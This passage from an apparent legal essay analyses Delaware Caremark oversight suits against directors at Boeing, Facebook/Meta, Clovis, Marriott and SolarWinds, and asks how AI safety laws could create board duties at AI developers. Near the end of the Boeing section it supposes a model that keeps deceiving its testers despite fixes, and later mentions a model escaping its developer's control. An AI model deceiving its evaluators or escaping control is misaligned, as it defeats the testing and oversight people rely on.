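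McCormick allowed the information-systems claim against the directors but dismissed the red-flags claim. Managers had decided what to tell the board and understated how serious it was, so the allegations suggested that the directors were uninformed, not that they had knowingly ignored warnings. She noted that the two claims often undermine each other, since a shareholder who proves that no information system existed will struggle to prove that warnings reached the board.

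In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, the chief executive and the chief scientific officer had to defend against claims that they knew about the red flags and failed to report them, but the chief financial officer did not, because FDA compliance was outside his area. In August, McCormick (2026) refused to let the remaining defendants seek judgment without a trial, except on whether part of the case was filed too late.

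Most shareholders could not have brought this case. A bankruptcy administrator controlled Teligent's successor, so in effect the company was suing its own former leaders. The administrator had managers' emails from the start and only had to state a claim that was "reasonably conceivable". An administrator of a bankrupt AI developer would have the same advantages.

### Demand futility and the need for documents

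An ordinary shareholder must first establish demand futility (that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue), using particular facts and without discovery. In her 2026 ruling on Boeing, Zurn described the analysis as "claim by claim, director by director". In an oversight case, the shareholder must show that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or depend on someone who does.

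The judge looks at the board in office when the shareholder sues. If a company has twelve directors and seven joined after an accident, the shareholder will probably fail, even with strong evidence against the other five and everyone who left. The shareholder would then have to ask the new board to sue, and could go to court only if the board wrongfully refused.

These rules make an inspection demand almost essential. Press reports can show that a product was dangerous, but they rarely show what each director knew. The Clovis shareholders made two inspection demands in 2016 and received about 3,000 pages, which let them cite specific board presentations. Without those pages, they would have known that the published response rate was wrong, but probably not that the directors had seen the evidence.

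A shareholder can sometimes support an oversight claim without inspecting company records. McCormick describes a 2020 case in which the judge inferred that directors knew about a former employee's lawsuit and a government subpoena because they had signed securities filings disclosing both. Inspection can also weaken a case. AmSouth's shareholders used Section 220 to obtain a policy requiring all employees to report suspicious transactions immediately, and Holland cited that policy as evidence that the board had done its job.

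The 2025 amendments' "actions taken" limit on board papers would not have been a serious obstacle in *Clovis*. This is because the directors signed the annual report and later a prospectus for selling new shares, and the misleading presentations were relevant to both. Emails like Teligent's would be much harder to get, so a shareholder will usually find it easier to investigate the directors than the officers who may have misled them.

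### Business risk and positive law

According to Slights, a board must monitor whether the company obeys positive law, but it has much more freedom over business risk, meaning the chance that a lawful plan will turn out badly. In a 2022 case that Zurn quotes, a judge noted that no Delaware decision had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case that might justify it. Delaware judges have dismissed several suits over cyberattacks partly on this ground.

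They give two main reasons. The first is that judges who already know a risk led to disaster are badly placed to decide whether it was reasonable to take it. The second is that directors have discretion over how much risk to accept, but none to break the law. Zurn quotes an opinion that describes business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance as "black and white".

The difference is often less clear than that. Caremark's lawyers thought the law on referrals was uncertain enough that they could defend the company's contracts. Even in a heavily regulated industry, a judge may treat repeated safety problems as an ordinary part of the business. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think the court treated many of the warnings the shareholders cited this way in its 2026 Boeing ruling.

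They contrast it with McCormick's 2025 decision about Regions Bank, which let the claim proceed. The directors there allegedly knew about illegal practices but let them continue for a year and a half while they planned how to replace the revenue. McCormick also accepted that a former executive's whistleblower complaint could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could together amount to one. Her approach would help a shareholder of an AI developer who had a departing safety researcher's complaint, if the complaint described a breach of law and had reached the board.

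Allen's opinion partly supports critics who want directors to monitor business risk as well. He wrote that a board's information system should cover both legal compliance and "business performance". Zurn's definition of a red flag includes signs that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". But when Allen discussed liability, he mentioned only losses from breaking legal standards, and later judges have mostly done the same.

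A more serious objection is that directors have the weakest oversight duties where legislators have passed the fewest laws, which is often the case with new technologies. Defenders of the distinction can reply that legislators are better placed than judges to set safety standards, and that these suits compensate companies, not victims. This reply is good when experts disagree about how much testing is enough, but much less persuasive when directors know a product is likely to kill people and no statute yet forbids selling it. Allen's point about diversified investors doesn't help in that second case either, because people harmed by a product can't offset the harm with gains elsewhere.

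### How AI laws could create oversight duties

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The first such case would probably center on whether the directors failed to oversee compliance with positive law or only failed to oversee business risk. If a developer released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and no law required the test, a judge would probably treat the omission as a business decision, even if the directors knew about it.

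Three recent laws could change that result:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Relevant duties | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents | The developer skips a test that its framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Staff confirm a serious incident and the developer reports it a week later |
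| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models, evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The developer releases a model without addressing a serious risk it has found |

The closest AI parallel to *Clovis* would be a case involving SB 53. Clovis partly chose the rules of its Roci trial, but breaking them put it in conflict with its regulator. Similarly, a large developer in California writes its own safety framework, and SB 53 then requires the developer to follow it. If directors let a release go ahead knowing that staff had skipped a promised test, a shareholder could argue that they had knowingly allowed the company to break the law. A board that had never set up a way to learn whether the company was following its framework would be open to an information-systems claim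 like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

The European rules come closest to requiring developers to control the danger itself. But they leave room for judgment about which evaluations and safeguards are adequate, so directors could often argue they had made a reasonable choice. Delaware judges would probably treat European law as positive law, though the leading oversight cases all concern American statutes.

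None of these laws covers every danger. SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that worsened individual users' mental illness would fall outside that definition, though other laws might apply.

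A shareholder would also have to connect the breach to a loss. California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a suit would be worth bringing only if the company lost much more from the accident itself or from the lawsuits and lost customers that followed. If the skipped test would not have revealed the danger, the directors could argue that the breach did not cause those losses.

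California's approach also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a company commits to a specific test before every release, a shareholder can later use that commitment as a clear standard against its directors. Promising only to test "as appropriate" may satisfy fewer critics, but it would make the directors much harder to sue.

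## The two Boeing suits, 2019 to 2026

Boeing's shareholders have twice sued its directors in the Court of Chancery over the safety of the 737 MAX. The same judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the Caremark test both times, letting the first suit proceed in 2021 and dismissing the second in 2026. Since the company, aircraft and judge were the same, the different outcomes came mostly from what the board had done and what its papers contained.

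### Two crashes and the first inspection

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157. One cause of both crashes was MCAS, software that could automatically push the plane's nose down and that reacted to false readings from a sensor. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that the software existed. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounded fleet at almost $20 billion, not counting lawsuits.

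New York State's public pension fund, which owned about 1.2 million Boeing shares, and a Colorado fund for firefighters and police officers obtained Boeing's records under Section 220. The New York State Comptroller's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2020) lists what they received. Boeing produced the minutes of every board and committee meeting related to the 737 MAX from 2010 to 2019, along with the papers directors received for those meetings. It used search terms agreed by both sides to select electronic messages from its chief engineer, the head of its commercial airplane division and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. It also handed over what it had given to Congress about the aircraft and to other shareholders who made inspection demands. In total, Boeing produced more than 44,100 documents and 630,000 pages.

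A shareholder could not count on getting so many documents today. The executives' messages and the congressional material, which probably made up most of the pages, are not on the amended statute's list of records.

The funds sued in June 2020 and filed a public version of their complaint that month. They later amended it, and the amended version became public in February 2021.

### What the directors had discussed

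According to the funds, safety played no part in the board's 2011 decision to redesign an existing plane instead of building a new one. Around that time, a departing director acknowledged that the board had no tools to oversee safety. In the following years, no procedure required managers to bring safety concerns about the 737 MAX to the directors.

The records were most damaging about the months between the two crashes. In Zurn's account, the directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. Muilenburg kept assuring them that Boeing had no safety problem. In December they awarded him more than $31 million, the highest pay of his tenure. In February 2019 they postponed any investigation of their own while regulators carried out theirs, and the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed the following month. The board began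 to set up its own means of monitoring airplane safety only after that second crash.

David Calhoun, a longtime director who became chief executive in January 2020, had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The board's records contradicted him. Zurn treated his statements as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a partial record. They expected the complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks to help them, but the case settled before anyone could test that.

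The directors also relied on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. Zurn answered that a company can satisfy its regulator's requirements while its board fails to monitor safety.

### The 2021 ruling and the settlement

On September 7, 2021, Zurn allowed both kinds of oversight claim against the directors to proceed. She found that the funds had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system for airplane safety and that it had ignored the Lion Air crash as a red flag. These two claims often undermine each other, but they were compatible here because the directors didn't need an internal system to learn about the crash.

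She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the funds had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. She also dismissed a claim over the board's decision to let Muilenburg leave with more than $38 million in unvested share awards.

The parties signed a settlement that November, and the court approved it in March 2022. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) describes the $237.5 million payment as part of one of the largest derivative settlements ever. Boeing also agreed to governance reforms:

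- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board
- an internal safety organisation that reports to that committee and to the chief engineer
- extensive safety reporting to the board
- at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate people as chief executive and board chair

These reforms produced many of the papers that Boeing's directors later used to defeat the second suit.

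### What the first inspection added

Others had already uncovered most of what the public knew about the aircraft. *The Seattle Times* had explained how Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the FAA approved an earlier version. House committee staff had described a "Culture of Concealment" in which Boeing withheld information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The older warnings in the complaint were also public, including the FAA's 2013 grounding of the 787 over battery fires and a 2014 Al Jazeera investigation in which workers at a Boeing plant doubted that its planes were fit to fly.

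The inspection mainly added evidence about the board. The minutes and Muilenburg's messages let the funds show when the directors met, what he told them and which subjects never came up. Some evidence had probably reached both Congress and the shareholders. After the Lion Air crash, for example, a Southwest Airlines executive learned that Boeing had sold an alert for disagreeing sensors as an optional extra, and he objected in writing to having to "buy safety warning information". The funds quoted his message, which could have come from the executives' files or from the material Boeing gave Congress.

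### The door plug and the borrowed documents

Before the door plug accident, Boeing had made promises to the government as well as to its shareholders. In January 2021 it settled a criminal charge over the 737 MAX by agreeing to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. It also promised better controls on manufacturing records, according to Zurn's 2026 opinion.

A door plug blew off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 on January 5, 2024, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing workers had opened the plug to replace them. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers made no record of removing the bolts and closed the plug without a quality inspection. The FAA later identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements, and the Justice Department concluded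 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement.

The second suit therefore looked promising. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) explains the suit's theory that directors should face stiffer liability when a company has misbehaved, reformed and then failed again.

The pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma had inspected Boeing's records under Section 220, but they also wanted documents the company had produced in a related federal case. In June 2025 Zurn halted discovery while Boeing's motion to dismiss was pending. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that she limited the funds to their Section 220 records at that stage.

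Until a shareholder establishes demand futility, the board controls the company's claims, including the power to take discovery on them. The rule protects that control as well as saving money, though it seems harsh here because handing over another copy would have cost Boeing very little. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* notes that the ruling followed long-standing precedent and left inspection as the main way to gather facts for such a complaint.

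One group of shareholders' lawyers can therefore already have an internal document that another group cannot use. If Boeing's engineers or managers wrote candid warnings that appeared in the federal production but not in the inspected records, Zurn never considered them.

### Ninety-five pages of warnings

Boeing's directors were receiving information about safety before the door plug accident. The new safety committee met at least twenty-three times in the two and a half years to July 2024. It received reports on safety risks, recent incidents and their causes, and a programme for employees to raise concerns. Managers were supposed to tell the directors about significant incidents within twenty-four hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks.

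The funds devoted ninety-five pages of their complaint to three years of these reports and treated nearly every update about manufacturing as a red flag. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn largely agreed, and worried that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting, a good practice, into evidence of disloyalty.

The reports covered seven topics:

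| Topic | What the directors heard | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Boeing had lost experienced workers in the pandemic and was struggling to recruit | Business risk |
| Supplier defects | Spirit's parts had flaws that Boeing had to repair | Business risk |
| Rework and out-of-sequence work | Repairs and delays were disrupting the assembly line | Business risk |
| Debris left in aircraft | Levels exceeded Boeing's internal limit | Unrelated to the accident |
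| Tools and parts | Audits had found weak tool controls, and unapproved parts posed a compliance risk | Unrelated to the accident |
| Interference and retaliation | Some staff who certify aircraft for the FAA alleged retaliation | Unrelated to the accident; the board had not seen the individual accounts in the complaint |
| Recordkeeping | Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, and the FAA had opened investigations | Managers were working on the certifications; the board did not know what the investigations concerned |

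The funds' strongest argument concerned recordkeeping, since the FAA requires records when workers remove parts and Boeing's workers had left no record of opening the door plug. Directors received compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 showing that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The funds relied on a plea agreement that Boeing signed after the accident to argue that some of these letters and notices concerned removals. Zurn rejected the argument as hindsight because nothing in the agreement implied that the directors had known about those particular actions.

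The directors knew more about false certifications, which Boeing calls noncompliant stamping. In 2022 they heard about new mandatory training, simpler instructions and a study of root causes. In 2023 they learned that noncompliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that these efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not think this required the board to act, because managers were still adjusting their response.

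The funds struggled because each warning had to concern compliance, be closely connected to the accident and be known to the directors. Spirit's defects were closely connected to the accident, since the workers had opened the plug to repair Spirit's rivets, but Zurn classed supplier defects as a business risk. The reports on debris and unapproved parts concerned compliance, but neither problem had contributed to the accident. The FAA's letters might have met all three conditions if the funds could have proved that the directors knew what the letters were about. McCormick's 2025 decision about Regions Bank, in which several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag, suggests that another judge might have given the combined warnings more weight.

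### The other claims

The funds also alleged that the directors had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared the case with one about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money. Zurn found little resemblance, because the funds did not allege that the targets themselves broke the law and the records showed managers postponing them. In April 2022, for example, managers expected to build thirty-eight 737 MAX planes a month by the end of the year, but by December they had moved the date to mid-2023.

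The plaintiffs also argued that the directors could not be impartial because they faced federal claims over allegedly misleading statements about safety oversight. A Virginia judge had allowed those claims to continue. Zurn replied that misdescribing oversight is a different wrong from failing to carry it out, and that the Virginia order contained no detailed findings about what the directors knew.

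Her conclusion about the directors also ended the claims against thirteen officers, because an impartial board could decide whether to sue them. As a result, neither Boeing suit reached the question of the officers' conduct, although the officers were much closer to the factory than the directors were.

### The two cases side by side

| | 737 MAX crashes | Door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
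| Board structure before the accident | No committee responsible for airplane safety, and no regular discussion of it | A safety committee with expert members, and discussion at every board meeting |
| Shareholders' records | More than 44,100 documents, including executives' messages and material given to Congress | Mainly board and committee papers; no access to the federal production |
| Theory | The board had no reporting system and ignored the first crash | The board ignored dozens of warnings and approved unsafe production targets |
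| Result | Claims against directors survived; $237.5 million settlement with reforms | Dismissed in full |
| What the public learned about the board | It responded slowly to the first crash and had no system for monitoring safety | It received detailed reports and knew that efforts to stop false certifications were not working |

Investigators again supplied the facts about the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board established that the bolts were missing and described "systemic nonconformance issues", while the FAA's audit covered wider manufacturing failures. The inspected records added evidence of what the directors had done, some of it favourable to them. In October 2023, for instance, the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its financial and operating problems. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and planned a visit to the factory,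 which took place less than two weeks later.

The public learned much of this because Boeing's side filed the records. The defendants supported their motion with roughly 150 exhibits, and Zurn cited them throughout. Neither side disputed that she could check the complaint against the exhibits. She could therefore read the funds' quotation about false certifications alongside the pages describing what managers were doing about the problem, which made it much harder to infer that the directors had ignored it.

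### Did the ruling reward oversight or excuse inaction?

News outlets do not seem to have reported an appeal by early December 2026, and the usual thirty-day deadline would have passed in September. Zurn had already joined the Delaware Supreme Court when she decided the case while sitting temporarily on her old court, so her new colleagues would have heard any appeal.

Law firms that advise companies mostly present the ruling as a reward for good oversight. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) calls it a practical roadmap for boards to assign responsibility for their most important risks, make sure that problems reach the right people, and keep a record of their involvement. Nelles, Traps and colleagues also stress conscientious oversight in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (2026), though their firm defended Boeing in the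 case. Wachtell Lipton (2026) emphasises that directors must make a good-faith effort but need not be infallible.

There is a good argument for this reading. If a judge counted every safety report against the directors who received it, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. The first suit had forced Boeing to tell its directors more, and if the funds had won a ruling, other companies might have concluded that telling directors more was a mistake.

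The less favourable reading is that directors are now safe if they receive bad news and leave it with management. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) advises that a shareholder must plead "fairly extreme facts" to survive a motion to dismiss. Boeing's directors heard for two years about false certifications that managers had failed to reduce. Zurn did not ask whether a careful board would have replaced those managers or slowed production, because carelessness was not enough for liability. A vague report also protected the directors better than a precise one, because the FAA's letters counted as a warning only if the board knew what they were about.

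Skadden also considers the timing significant, because other states have been trying to attract Delaware companies by arguing that Delaware's courts are too hard on directors. That competition may not have influenced Zurn, who relied heavily on older precedents.

The funds probably made her decision easier by calling so many reports red flags. A shorter complaint about false certifications and the FAA's investigations would have forced her to look more closely at what the directors did when the fixes failed, although the funds would still have needed to connect those failures to the accident and show bad faith. The ruling gives boards a strong reason to set up safety reporting and a much weaker one to intervene when the reports show no improvement. Suppose an AI developer's safety team told the board every quarter that a model was still deceiving its testers and that the latest fix had failed.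 If managers kept trying new fixes and no law required the company to stop, its directors could rely on the second Boeing case in their defense even if they never delayed a release.

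## What shareholder suits have brought out at technology companies

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is a closer parallel to an AI developer than Boeing is. Its shareholders inspected its records and sued its directors, and after seven years their case became the first Caremark claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

### The quiz app and the consent decree

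In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time also let the quiz collect some of their friends' data. Kogan's company sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. When *The Guardian* reported the sale in December 2015, Facebook obtained written assurances that the data no longer existed, but it did not audit the breach or tell its users or regulators. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data, which came from as many as 87 million people. This account is from *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation* (Slights, 2019).

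A construction workers' union fund demanded records that April. Facebook sent 1,694 pages, but 1,612 of them had no legible text beyond a title or similar label. Facebook argued that the fund had no credible basis for suspecting the directors, because outsiders had abused an adequate privacy system. This argument had some support, since an independent firm had certified three times that Facebook's privacy controls were good enough, and in 2017 Facebook's staff had acted against 370,000 apps that broke the rules.

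Slights found a credible basis anyway, largely because of a 2011 consent decree, a binding settlement between Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The decree required Facebook to run a detailed privacy programme, have outsiders assess it every two years for twenty years, and give a copy of the decree to every director. Slights treated these obligations as "much like positive law". Without the decree, Facebook could have described its data-sharing as a business decision that turned out badly. The decree also helped show what the directors knew, since they were supposed to have received it.

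The rest of the evidence came from journalists, regulators, other lawsuits and a committee of the British Parliament. The committee had published Facebook executives' emails and concluded that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with the decree. *The New York Times* had reported that the head of security, Alex Stamos, warned the board in September 2017 that suspicious Russian activity was continuing on the platform. Sheryl Sandberg, a director and the chief operating officer, reportedly yelled "You threw us under the bus!" at him.

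The committee published the emails and its report months after the shareholders' demand. Since the 2026 Paramount decision, a judge may consider evidence that emerges after a demand only in exceptional circumstances, so a shareholder in the same position today might have to send a second demand.

But in October 2019 Slights refused a Pennsylvania transit authority's demand for Facebook's records about executives' pay during a period of slowing revenue growth. Potter Anderson's *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Facebook, Inc* (2019) explains that the authority had no credible basis for suspecting that the board set the pay in bad faith.

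### What Facebook had to produce

Slights ordered Facebook to produce five kinds of record. The amended statute would make several of them harder to get:

| Records ordered in 2019 | Period | Available under the amended statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Board documents about government investigations into privacy | From February 2017 | Yes, if they are minutes or papers connected with actions taken |
| Formal privacy policies | From January 2013 | Normally only if the board received them in connection with actions taken |
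| Audits of privacy controls and compliance with the decree | From January 2013 | Normally only if the board received them in connection with actions taken |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Most recent | Yes |
| Emails to, from or copied to directors, from four people's files | From February 2017 | Only if the shareholder proves a compelling need |

The four people were Stamos, Sandberg, the chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Erskine Bowles, who chaired the audit committee. Slights ordered the company to produce the emails because the redacted minutes contained almost nothing relevant and there was evidence that directors discussed data privacy by email. He refused requests for the general counsel's files, privileged documents, and messages among managers that no director had received.

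The shareholders had rewritten their list of requests several times, and Slights complained that many of them "landed with the precision of buckshot". He held the shareholders to the version in the pre-trial order. Facebook produced 4,675 records totalling 33,888 pages over almost two years, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025).

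### What the complaints revealed

Rhode Island's pension fund separately inspected records about Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which was for $5 billion. Its complaint, made public in September 2021, cited board minutes to allege that Facebook had refused to settle unless the FTC let Zuckerberg escape personal liability, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Paid the FTC Billions to Personally Protect Zuckerberg, Lawsuit Claims*.

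Slights mentioned this condition in the February 2021 ruling that gave the fund access to directors' emails about the negotiations, but few people seem to have noticed. Seven months later, a Politico report quoted in *Facebook Sued By Pension Funds Over Alleged Governance Issues* (Hendrix, 2021) described the condition as previously unknown.

Long passages of the complaint were redacted, and Gizmodo judged that most of the rest repeated what was already public. The public learned what Facebook's staff had known about Cambridge Analytica mainly from other sources. For example, the attorney general of Washington, DC had released messages in which employees asked for help investigating the "sketchy" firm. The shareholders mainly showed how the board had dealt with the FTC after the scandal, which is useful for judging the directors but reveals much less about how the company handled users' data.

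The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the breach-of-duty claims against directors and officers and an insider-trading claim against Zuckerberg alone. He called the complaint "encyclopedic and specific" and said it described directors who were "on notice of the law breaking", according to SecurityWeek. He also doubted that a majority of the board would confront Zuckerberg, because many directors had close personal and business ties to him. Those ties made demand futility easier to establish than at a company without a dominant founder.

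### Nine million pages and one day of trial

In discovery, the shareholders then received more than 1.7 million documents totaling over nine million pages, more than 260 times as many pages as the first inspection had produced. They subpoenaed over thirty outside companies and individuals and questioned more than two dozen witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg and Sandberg.

In January 2025, Laster sanctioned Sandberg for deleting emails from her Gmail account and thought they likely included the most sensitive and revealing exchanges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Sandberg Sanctioned in Delaware for Lost Emails* (2025).

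The trial opened on July 16, 2025, before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, and was due to last eight days. Jeffrey Zients, a director at the time of the FTC settlement, testified that the board had asked its lawyers to offer the FTC billions of dollars but reject any deal that held Zuckerberg personally responsible. He said the directors wanted to put the matter behind them, considered Zuckerberg essential to the business, and had seen no indication that he was personally involved in the privacy failures. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) summarises his testimony.

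Zients therefore confirmed under oath the condition that Rhode Island had found in the minutes, but gave an explanation consistent with good faith. McCormick did not have to decide whether to believe it, because the parties settled the next morning.

They disclosed the terms in November 2025, and the court approved them in April 2026. Meta receives $190 million, less the shareholders' legal fees and expenses. The shareholders had sought $8 billion. The directors' liability insurance paid the settlement, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

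The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) also lists changes to Meta's governance:

- a board committee receives summaries of all identified privacy issues every quarter
- employees can report suspected privacy violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation
- directors have their own code of conduct
- Zuckerberg no longer decides whether other directors have conflicts of interest
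- the chief legal officer or a delegate must approve executives' share-trading plans

The first of these could matter most to future shareholders because it creates regular board-level records about privacy, though nothing in the list requires Meta to publish them.

The Facebook settlement kept Zuckerberg, Sandberg and several other prominent directors from testifying in public. The shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott describe the nine million pages as confidential. The directors, who denied wrongdoing, also lost the chance to present their defence that Facebook had robust privacy controls and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company. The settlement notice attached both sides' pre-trial briefs, so outsiders can compare their arguments, but no judge has ruled which account is right.

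### The Marriott and SolarWinds hacks

Shareholders of two hacked companies did much worse. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. Marriott announced that the hackers might have accessed the records of up to 500 million guests. A pension fund sued Marriott's directors in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*.

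Marriott's board and audit committee had received regular reports on cybersecurity. The directors had heard about weaknesses at Starwood, including that its standards did not require hotels to follow the payment card industry's security rules, and managers had said they were addressing the problems. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the fund's suit in October 2021. She accepted that cybersecurity had become a risk boards must take seriously, but found that the card industry's rules were private standards, not law, and that the fund had not shown that the directors knowingly let Marriott break any statute.

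SolarWinds makes network management software. Hackers, whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in updates that as many as 18,000 customers installed. The attack became public in December 2020. The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity. One had received a briefing in February 2019, but shareholders who sued alleged that neither had reported to the full board on it for about two years.

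In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock thought SolarWinds' directors had shown poor oversight but not bad faith, since the board's committees were real and one had discussed cybersecurity. The shareholders also had not identified any law requiring the security measures they thought the company should have taken. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

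Marriott and SolarWinds were victims of crime, whereas in most Caremark cases the company's own employees broke the law. The judges treated security as a business risk because deciding how much to spend on keeping criminals out is much like deciding how much to spend on insurance. That argument is weaker when a company holds something that could badly hurt other people if stolen, because the company then suffers only part of the harm from poor security.

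### How much a prior order helps

Facebook had also blamed outsiders, but its shareholders still got documents and a trial. The most important difference from Marriott and SolarWinds is Facebook's consent decree, because it made protecting users' data from outsiders a legal duty. Facebook had also chosen to let apps collect users' data, whereas hackers broke into Marriott's and SolarWinds' systems. In addition, Facebook's directors were unusually close to the man they would have had to sue.

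The other successful oversight suits fit the same pattern. Blue Bell had to follow food safety law, and Clovis was testing a drug under rules tied to federal approval. But an order or statute isn't enough by itself. Boeing had settled a criminal charge in 2021 and was subject to detailed aviation rules, but the shareholders who sued over the door plug could not show that the directors knew of relevant violations. Facebook's decree was more useful to shareholders because it required the company to give every director a copy.

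If a regulator settles with an AI developer over unsafe testing, it could help future shareholders by requiring the company to give its directors the order and every later assessment. A shareholder could then cite a clear legal duty and request the board papers.

The theft of an AI model would test the distinction between Facebook and the hacked companies. If hackers copied a developer's most capable model and used it to attack hospitals, and no relevant statute existed, the directors could rely on *Bingle*. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, which must also describe how the developers secure unreleased models against theft. A shareholder could therefore sue over a promised safeguard that the directors knew the company had skipped, even though outsiders carried out the theft.

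### Suits over AI products

Shareholders might have inspected records about AI at Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia without the public knowing. At Meta, the closest parallel to a suit over an AI product is one over sex trafficking and child exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island and other investors filed a redacted public version of their *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2023) in March 2023. That June, Zuckerberg and other executives asked the Court of Chancery to dismiss the suit as premature and speculative, according to Konnath's *Zuckerberg, Other Meta Execs Slam Human Trafficking Suit* (2023). The suit concerns harm that people do to each other on the company's platforms, while any similar suit over a chatbot would have to deal with harm done by the product itself.

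Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk in 2024 for founding xAI, alleging that he had taken an opportunity that belonged to Tesla. Neither suit concerns severe AI risk, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

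## How liability shapes what boards write down

If one of the quarterly privacy summaries required by the Facebook settlement describes a serious breach of the law and Meta's directors do nothing, a future shareholder will have written proof that they knew. If the company stopped writing the summaries, the shareholder could argue that the directors had no means of finding out. Any board that oversees a dangerous product has the same problem, because a written warning is evidence that the directors knew, and a judge can infer from a lack of records that they did nothing.

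### The inference from missing documents

In the 2021 Boeing ruling, Zurn inferred that favourable evidence missing from the documents Boeing produced did not exist. That inference comes from Glasscock (2020), the ruling in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, an oversight case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen.

A subsidiary known as Pharmacy filled syringes with cancer drugs and sold them to doctors. Drug makers put slightly more in each vial than a patient needs, to allow for human error and air bubbles. According to the complaint, Pharmacy illegally pooled the leftovers in unsterile conditions and sold them as extra doses. Between 2007 and 2013 it found more than 32,000 syringes containing visible particles, which employees called "floaters". It sent only 82 of more than nine million syringes to an outside laboratory for sterility testing.

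The shareholders had inspected AmerisourceBergen's records before suing. A court order required the company's lawyer to certify that the production was complete, apart from privileged documents. Glasscock reasoned that if an event would be expected to leave the company with a document, and the company produced none, the shareholders were entitled to the inference that the event had not occurred. He took the rule from a case decided four months earlier, which cited a 2018 Delaware Supreme Court decision.

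The rule is reasonable because the company holds the evidence. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's observation that the company is probably the only party that knows which of its records are relevant. A company that has a document clearing its directors also has a strong reason to produce it.

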